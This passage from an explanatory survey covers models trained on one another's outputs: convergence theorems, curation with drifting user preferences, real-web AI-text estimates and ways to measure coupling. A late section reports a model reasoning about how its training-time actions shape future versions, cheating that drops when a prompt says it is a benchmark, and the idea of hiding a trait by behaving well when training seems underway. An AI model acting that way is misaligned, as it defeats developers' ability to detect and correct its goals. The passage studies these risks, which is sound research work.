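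A high reward didn't mean good images either. In several settings, many images turned into nearly uniform patches of color with no recognizable objects. The reward weighted color ten times as heavily as a term that kept the overall color statistics realistic. These runs were meant as stress tests.

The third experiment used two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. One summarized long news articles and the other paraphrased short texts. In each round, each copy trained on 1,024 examples from the other and no real data. The summarizer's reward favored summaries of about 12 tokens that kept the article's most frequent words without copying phrases.

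Each model's reward hardly changed on its own task but rose on the other task's inputs. Training had changed how the summarizer handled short texts, but its test used only long articles. Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. A developer who tests a model only on its main task could miss a strong coupling.

### Preferences that drift with the model

Users' tastes may also change in response to what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a single model that generates n kinds of item. Each item has a feature vector of length 1, and users have a preference vector w of length at most 1. An item's reward r is the dot product of the two vectors. Users pick among K items with probabilities proportional to e^(τr), where τ sets how strongly reward affects their choice. At τ = 0 they choose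 uniformly at random. After each round, w moves a fraction β of the way towards the average feature vector of the model's outputs.

This drift can change which item wins. Suppose two items have perpendicular features, τ = 1 and K is very large. Item 1 makes up 60 percent of outputs, but its reward is 0.1 lower than item 2's. If preferences stay fixed, the log-odds of item 1 fall by 0.1 in every round, and item 2 wins. If w moves halfway in each round, item 1's reward is 0.03 higher than item 2's after one round because users have seen more of item 1, and item 1 wins.

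Without any real data, each item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users want nothing else. Wei and colleagues prove that the system locks in to such an equilibrium if it starts close enough. The theorem covers only large initial advantages, although they describe the result as a victory for whichever item has an initial advantage. When the items' features are perpendicular, the theorem requires the item to make up more than 87.5 percent of outputs at the start and w to be within 0.25 of the item's features.

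Real data can replace these n equilibria with a single one that attracts every starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if

s·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where

L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ))

L_w = 2τ·e^(4τ)

L_p limits how strongly the curated distribution responds to a change in the model, and L_w limits how strongly it responds to a change in preferences.

| Sharpness τ | L_p | 2L_w | Synthetic share must be below |
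|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 139 | 218 | 0.28% |
| 5 | 970 million | 9.7 billion | 0.00000001% |

The constants are far from tight. At τ = 0, curation has no effect and the system converges for every s below 1, but the theorem requires s < 1/6. With two items and very large K, the exact sensitivity of the curation step is at most e^(2τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 1, compared with 139 in the theorem. The appendix derives a value of L_p half as large as the theorem's, but using it would raise the permitted share at τ = 1 only to 0.35 percent.

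### Image and text experiments with drifting preferences

All the main experiments used τ = 5, for which the theorem allows only about one synthetic example in 11 billion. The first experiment trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds with β = 0.01. With only curated synthetic data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent when users initially preferred airplanes. Cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred cats.

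At s = 0.1, the classes stayed close to equal from both starting points. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence for a single equilibrium, but the evidence is weak. With β = 0.01, w is still about 82 percent of its initial value after 20 rounds, so the two groups of users still had very different preferences. The outputs were similar mainly because 90 percent of the training data were the same balanced photographs.

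At s = 0.5, starting with a preference for airplanes, the airplane share settled at about 50 percent. An exact calculation for ten classes with perpendicular features and very large K gives the same number. It also shows that several equilibria are stable at this s, one with equal classes and one for each class in which that class makes up about half of the outputs. These lopsided equilibria exist only when s is above about 0.43. In this idealized case, a developer could use far more synthetic data than the theorem allows before they appear.

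The outputs of a second image generator, a diffusion model, concentrated more slowly, with airplanes reaching 58 to 59 percent after ten rounds in three separate runs. The language model GPT-2, retrained on news stories in four categories, produced over 90 percent sports stories by round ten when users initially preferred sports and the training data were all synthetic. Science and technology stories took over when users preferred those. GPT-2 fitted the theory less well than the image models. Even when it trained only on balanced real data, its outputs weren't balanced.

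### A minimum share that needs no convergence

Wei and colleagues also choose the real data so that no protected class disappears. Curated data can't contain a negative amount of any class, so a model that reproduces its training mixture gives each class a share of at least

(1 − s) × the class's share of the real data

They state this guarantee for the single equilibrium and assume the strict condition on s. But the same argument applies to every round after the first, whether or not the system converges. For instance, if all the real examples are safe, the unsafe rate never exceeds s, whatever users choose, so the whole path stays acceptable if s is below the tolerated rate.

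In one test, four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes each had to keep at least 8 percent of the outputs. At s = 0.67, this requires each of the four to make up about 24 percent of the real data, for a total of 97 percent. After 20 rounds, each class had between 8.4 and 11.3 percent of the outputs. Balanced real data met the target at s = 0.2 but not at s = 0.5. Although real images of the four classes were assumed to be expensive, the designed mixture at s = 0.67 cost a third less per round than balanced data at s = 0.2, because it needed fewer real images.

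The guarantee fails if the model doesn't reproduce its training mixture. GPT-2 produced only about 37.5 percent of the share of world news that the theory predicted. Wei and colleagues compensated by planning for a minimum share of 40 percent to reach 15 percent, but world news ended at 14 percent.

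## Which assumptions fail for real models

The convergence theorems mostly describe learners that find the exact minimum of a well-curved loss in every round, on data mixed by a fixed rule. Large models differ from these learners in at least six ways. Weaker theorems still apply for some of these differences.

### Flat directions

The contraction proofs assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least μ in every direction. This limits how far a change in the data can move the parameters. If the curvature is zero in some direction, there is no such limit, and training does not correct a perturbation in that direction.

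Neural networks have many flat directions, some of which come from symmetry. For example, if the output depends on two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged on any data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) counts the zero-curvature directions that symmetry forces on a simple network of width h. Their number grows like h² with ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, and at least like h with GELU, a smoother alternative.

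Other directions are only nearly flat. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) calculates every curvature of five trained networks with 4,611 parameters each. About 23 directions account for almost all the curvature, and the curvatures of the rest decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. The contraction condition requires the sensitivity ε to be below μ/L, and L is at least as large as the largest curvature. If the smallest curvature is a billionth of the largest, the theorem applies only when the sensitivity is below one billionth.

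*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) examines training in such a landscape by starting 1,000 separate runs of stochastic gradient descent from the same trained network, which had 386 parameters. The spread between runs leveled off in some directions but was still changing in others when the experiment ended.

There is less evidence for large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvature of the loss for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a standard set of Wikipedia text. It found large negative values, so the model is not at a minimum of that loss. The paper calls the result only indicative, because OpenAI hasn't published its training details and the loss it actually minimized may have a different shape.

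Flat directions do no harm if they leave the outputs unchanged. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore prove a contraction for predictions instead of parameters. They assume that the data respond to what the model predicts, and that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions. Squared error meets the second condition for any network, however flat it is in the parameters. The contraction factor is

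M√(Cε)/μ

Here μ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the predictions, and M is the loss's steepest slope. C limits how many times rarer any input can become after deployment, and ε limits how far the data move for a given squared change in predictions.

The guarantee requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if deploying one model produces data that could never occur under another. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the less strict Wasserstein distance is not enough to guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, retraining turns a model with slope u/ε into one with slope 3.75/(uε), so u can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small ε is.

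The theorem also assumes that averaging any two networks' predictions gives predictions that a network in the class can produce. A version for squared error drops this assumption and shows that predictions reach a neighborhood of the stable point if the contraction factor is below 1/2. The neighborhood shrinks as the networks get better at approximating the ideal predictions.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on credit scoring, using a network with six hidden units. In the simulation, rejected applicants drew new values for the features that are easy to change. A parameter δ set the minimum chance of rejection, and the theorem guaranteed convergence near a stable point for δ above 0.67. Retraining converged at both values they tried above that limit, 0.7 and 0.9.

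This guarantee only covers predictions on inputs like those in the original data. Moving a model's parameters along a flat direction barely changes its predictions on those inputs, but it can change how the model answers an unusual prompt. Alignment often depends on how a model answers such prompts, where the theorem offers little protection.

### Approximate training on finite samples

In most of the theorems, G returns the exact minimum of the loss on unlimited data. Real training stops early and uses a finite sample. If G is a contraction with factor c and each round lands within a distance e of where G would put the learners, their distance d from the fixed point satisfies

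new d ≤ c·d + e

so d eventually falls to about e/(1 − c) or less. That is 2e at c = 0.5 and 10e at c = 0.9. The learners still settle near the fixed point, but only as near as the errors allow.

Flatness makes e larger. If training stops when the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the parameters can be as far as √(0.02/μ) away. This distance is 0.14 when μ = 1 and 14 when μ = 0.0001. Sampling errors can also accumulate where G does not pull the parameters back, as with the Gaussian that lost its variance when refitted to its own samples.

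When the loss is strongly convex, training on finite samples need not prevent convergence. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists many noisy training methods that still converge to a stable point under the usual conditions. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) drops the convexity assumption and studies a developer who repeatedly deploys the model, draws one data point from the resulting distribution and takes one gradient step. It requires a smooth loss and a limit on how much the loss can change when the data shift.

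Their proof tracks the loss on the current data. A step of size a lowers this loss by at least about a/2 times the squared slope, apart from a noise term of order a². Deploying the new model then changes the data, which can raise the loss by at most Kε times the distance moved. Here K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. That distance is a times the size of the noisy gradient. The fall and the rise are both proportional to a, so smaller steps don't remove the problem. Progress is guaranteed only until the two balance:

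squared slope ≈ 2Kε × size of the noisy gradient

For Kε = 0.01 and noise of size 1, the slope can stay at about 0.14. Without noise, the gradient equals the slope, and the balance is at 0.02.

Li and Wai also prove that this remaining slope shrinks if the developer takes many steps between deployments, as real developers do, since much of the noise cancels before the data change in response to the model. But the result doesn't identify which of the many points with a small slope the model reaches, and that point may not be a minimum.

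### A handful of generations on irregular schedules

Convergence theorems describe what happens over many rounds of retraining, but model families have been through only a few. The training records that Vu and colleagues compiled cover four versions each of Llama and GPT. After four rounds, a contraction factor of 0.9 can leave 66 percent of the initial error, while a factor of 0.5 leaves at most about 6 percent. A spectral radius of 1.1 makes the system unstable, but at that rate an error grows by only 46 percent in four rounds. Early growth can also differ greatly from the long-run rate. In the earlier example of a one-way link with a response of 3, the spectral radius is zero, yet an error in B triples when it reaches A.

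The ODE limit needs even more rounds. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, four rounds cover only 2.1 units of ODE time, and the two mean-estimating learners at s = 0.5 would still have 27 percent of any error they shared at the start. There is also little reason to expect shrinking steps from a developer who trains each version on a fresh sample of fixed size, so guarantees that need them, such as the lock-in bounds, don't apply. However, an escape that takes thousands of rounds on average is unlikely to happen within four.

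Many more rounds can happen inside a single release when a model is trained by reinforcement learning, because it repeatedly generates answers and trains on them. The theory of small noisy steps therefore fits better, but the rounds may not be synchronized. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a system that runs generation and training separately so that neither waits for the other. The model can then train on answers from a slightly older version of itself.

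Different developers' releases aren't synchronized either. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, only 59 days later. The newer version added a major round of training for work as an agent. Most of the theorems have every learner retrain at once, and this can matter. Suppose that, measured from the fixed point,

new a = 2a − 2b

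new b = 2a − 2b

If A and B retrain at the same time, their errors become equal after one round and vanish after two. If they take turns, the errors eventually grow by a factor of about 4.8 each time both have retrained.

The comparison-matrix test of Wei and colleagues rules out such cases, although they state it only for simultaneous retraining. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, we can rescale each model's error so that, near the fixed point, a retrained model's error is at most c times the largest recent error in the network, for some c below 1. The largest error then shrinks whatever order the models are retrained in, as long as every developer keeps retraining and nobody uses outputs older than some fixed age. In the example, every entry of the comparison matrix is 2, so its spectral radius is 4 and the pair fails the test.

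### Data sources that change

The retraining map also assumes that each learner's sources and synthetic share stay the same, but the share of AI writing on the web is rising quickly. The best current estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026 and corrected for pages that AI detectors miss or wrongly flag. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

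In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues but reported the share of flagged pages without correcting for errors. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text. The difference in language can't explain the gap between the two estimates, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more common in English.

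The share was 35 percent among pages that Pew Research Center could date to after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carried a date, and Pew notes that these aren't a random subset. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found 35 percent for websites newly published by mid-2025. The firm Graphite found that AI's share of new English articles had stayed near one half since early 2025, as Axios reported in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

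| Pages counted | Share with AI text | Study |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the most central domains, August 2026 | 11.6% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the least central domains, August 2026 | 27.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
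| New websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| New English articles since early 2025 | About 50% | Graphite, in Axios |

All these figures are well below Europol's 2022 forecast that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026 (cited in Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

None of them is a synthetic share as the theorems define it. A developer who favors widely linked sites will collect less AI text than the average suggests, while one who generates training data on purpose will use more. Filtering also changes the share. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies tools that trap web crawlers in mazes of automatically generated nonsense. When the researchers reproduced the filters behind FineWeb, a public training dataset, 3 percent of the archived maze pages passed. They also found one such page in the released dataset, where the language filter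 had rated it English with 98.5 percent confidence. Filters that let some nonsense through are unlikely to remove most of the fluent text that language models write.

A slow change in the mixture doesn't undermine stability. Suppose that each round's map is a contraction with factor c and that the fixed point moves by at most v between rounds. The learners then eventually stay within cv/(1 − c) of it. If s for the two mean-estimating learners rose from 0.24 to 0.32 in one round, roughly a year's growth on the web, A's fixed point would move from 0.19 to 0.24. At that pace, the lag would be about 0.02. The larger concern is that as the fixed point moves, it takes A further from its own real data.

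Convergence is harder to guarantee when the training mixture depends on the models. Suppose A's developer reduces s, the share of B's output in A's training data, as b rises. A's response to B is then s + b·s′, where s′ is the rate at which s changes with b. At the usual fixed point for s = 0.5, b is 2/3. If s falls by 0.005 for each rise of 0.01 in b, A's response drops from 0.5 to 0.17, which makes the pair more stable. But if s falls by 0.04 for the same rise, the response becomes −2.2 and the spectral radius 1.04, so a filter that reacts this sharply prevents full retraining from converging.

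Keeping some old data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) builds on the approach of Mofakhami and colleagues and proves that training on the last two rounds' data multiplies their contraction factor by √3/2, or about 0.87. Retraining can therefore converge when the original factor is as high as 1.15, though the bound shrinks only once every two rounds. The proof's guarantee for windows of up to five rounds is at least as strong as for the latest data alone, but it gets weaker for longer windows.

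### A fixed point near the starting point

Wei and colleagues' network theorem assumes that a fixed point exists. They explain that proving this usually requires G to be continuous and to keep the parameters within a closed, bounded region. A developer can keep weights bounded by capping them. Continuity is harder, because when a loss has two almost equally deep minima, a tiny change in the data can change which one is lowest, making the trained parameters jump. In the earlier example where the outcome flips when the prediction reaches 1/2, a jump like this leaves the system with no stable point.

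Wei and colleagues' local theorem also assumes that training starts close enough to the fixed point. They start each model at the optimum for its own real data, but the theorem does not guarantee that this start is close enough.

The ball argument from the section on alignment avoids both assumptions because it also proves that a fixed point exists near the starting point. A developer could measure how far the first round moves the models, but would still need a bound on the contraction factor throughout the ball. If no fixed point exists, Farina and Perdomo's result can still provide a stable mixture of models.

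### Outputs that depend on how people will use them

All the theorems assume that a model's current parameters determine the distribution of its outputs, and that the model produces the same kind of output whether a user reads it or a developer trains on it. Recent models don't always behave this way.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. In some cases it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later. Researchers at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests and call it update-aware reasoning. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

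In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. But the same reasoning could lead a misaligned model to behave well during training so that its goals survive. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. They observed what the model considers when it acts, but did not show that this reasoning changed any later model.

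Some evidence also suggests that a model's outputs depend on what they appear to be used for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same statement lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The post describes the work as very tentative.

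G can still exist, because the parameters also determine how a model behaves when it expects to be in training, but the strength of the coupling changes. Suppose a trait has strength x, real data don't contain it, and ordinary retraining passes it on with strength s·x. The trait then dies out for any s below 1. If the model shows the trait k times as strongly in outputs that it expects developers to train on, the next version has the trait with strength ks·x. At s = 0.5, k = 2 is enough to preserve the trait indefinitely.

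If a model hides a trait by behaving well whenever it appears to be in training, its behavior elsewhere doesn't affect the training loss, so more rounds of retraining won't correct the trait. A developer who measures the alignment score J only in tests the model can recognize won't see the problem either.

### How far the experiments support the theory

Defenders of the theory can reply that experiments often agree with it even where its assumptions fail. Mofakhami and colleagues trained their networks only approximately, and retraining still converged where the theorem predicted it would. Vu and colleagues proved their results for linear regression, then found that language models learned from each other and grew more alike, in line with the formulas. Wei and colleagues present their image experiments as a test of whether the theory's qualitative predictions hold with finite data and imperfect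 training.

These experiments are good evidence that convergence doesn't require strong convexity or exact optimization. They provide much less evidence about the other assumptions, because the researchers mostly retrained all the models simultaneously, with fixed sources and shares, for at most a few dozen rounds. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters in the language experiments, and the tests weren't designed to detect outputs that depend on their expected use.

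Most of the theorems also give only sufficient conditions, so convergence outside those conditions is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Numerical predictions are a stricter test, and the results are mixed. In the curation experiments with drifting preferences, the predicted shares were close for an image generator but far off for GPT-2.

### Measuring the coupling between deployed models

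There appears to be no published estimate of a coupling constant or spectral radius for deployed models. Opinions differ even on whether the coupling is strong. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* disagrees with the US official Reuters quoted, arguing that distillation isn't the major factor in Chinese developers' progress.

Existing tools don't measure how strongly one model responds to another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights to test whether their developers trained them independently. The test detected the link between Llama 2 and its descendant Vicuna even after the researchers had retrained one component in each of Vicuna's layers. But its result is a p-value, which measures only how strong the evidence for a link is.

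In the misalignment experiments of Askin and colleagues, dividing the rise in the students' misalignment rate by the initial gap between teachers and students gives a rough estimate of the coupling for a single link. For students that imitated the teachers' filtered text, the estimate is about 0.66 on general topics and 0.25 on mathematics problems. These students trained only on teachers' outputs, so a student that also trained on real data would probably respond less.

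Researchers could extend this to a network of models in four steps:

1. Choose a behavior that they can score in every model, and fine-tune a copy of model A so that its score changes by a known amount.
2. Generate two datasets from the same prompts, one with the original A and one with the altered copy, and put both through each developer's usual filters and mixture.
3. Retrain every model twice, once with each dataset, keeping everything else the same.
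4. Divide each model's difference in score by the change made to A. This gives one column of a response matrix. Repeat the procedure for every other model.

Suppose the matrix for two models is

[[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]

If A's unsafe rate rises by 10 points, A's next version is 2 points worse and B's is 4 points worse. The matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.2, so its spectral radius is 0.5. It also predicts that after a second round of retraining, A will be 1.6 points worse and B 1.2 points worse, which can be tested by running that round. If the prediction failed, either the response would be nonlinear or the coupling would run through behavior that the score doesn't measure.

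Noise would make entries this small hard to estimate. If each score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single comparison with a 10-point change estimates each entry with a standard error of about 0.14, which is too imprecise. With 16 runs for each dataset, the error falls to about 0.035. Retraining the largest models this often would be too expensive, so researchers would have to use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training. They could also borrow the method in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

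The result would cover only the behaviors that researchers chose to score. A matrix for unsafe answers could have a spectral radius of 0.5 while an unmeasured trait grew every round, as might happen with traits that pass between models through lists of numbers. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurement whenever developers changed their filters or sources.
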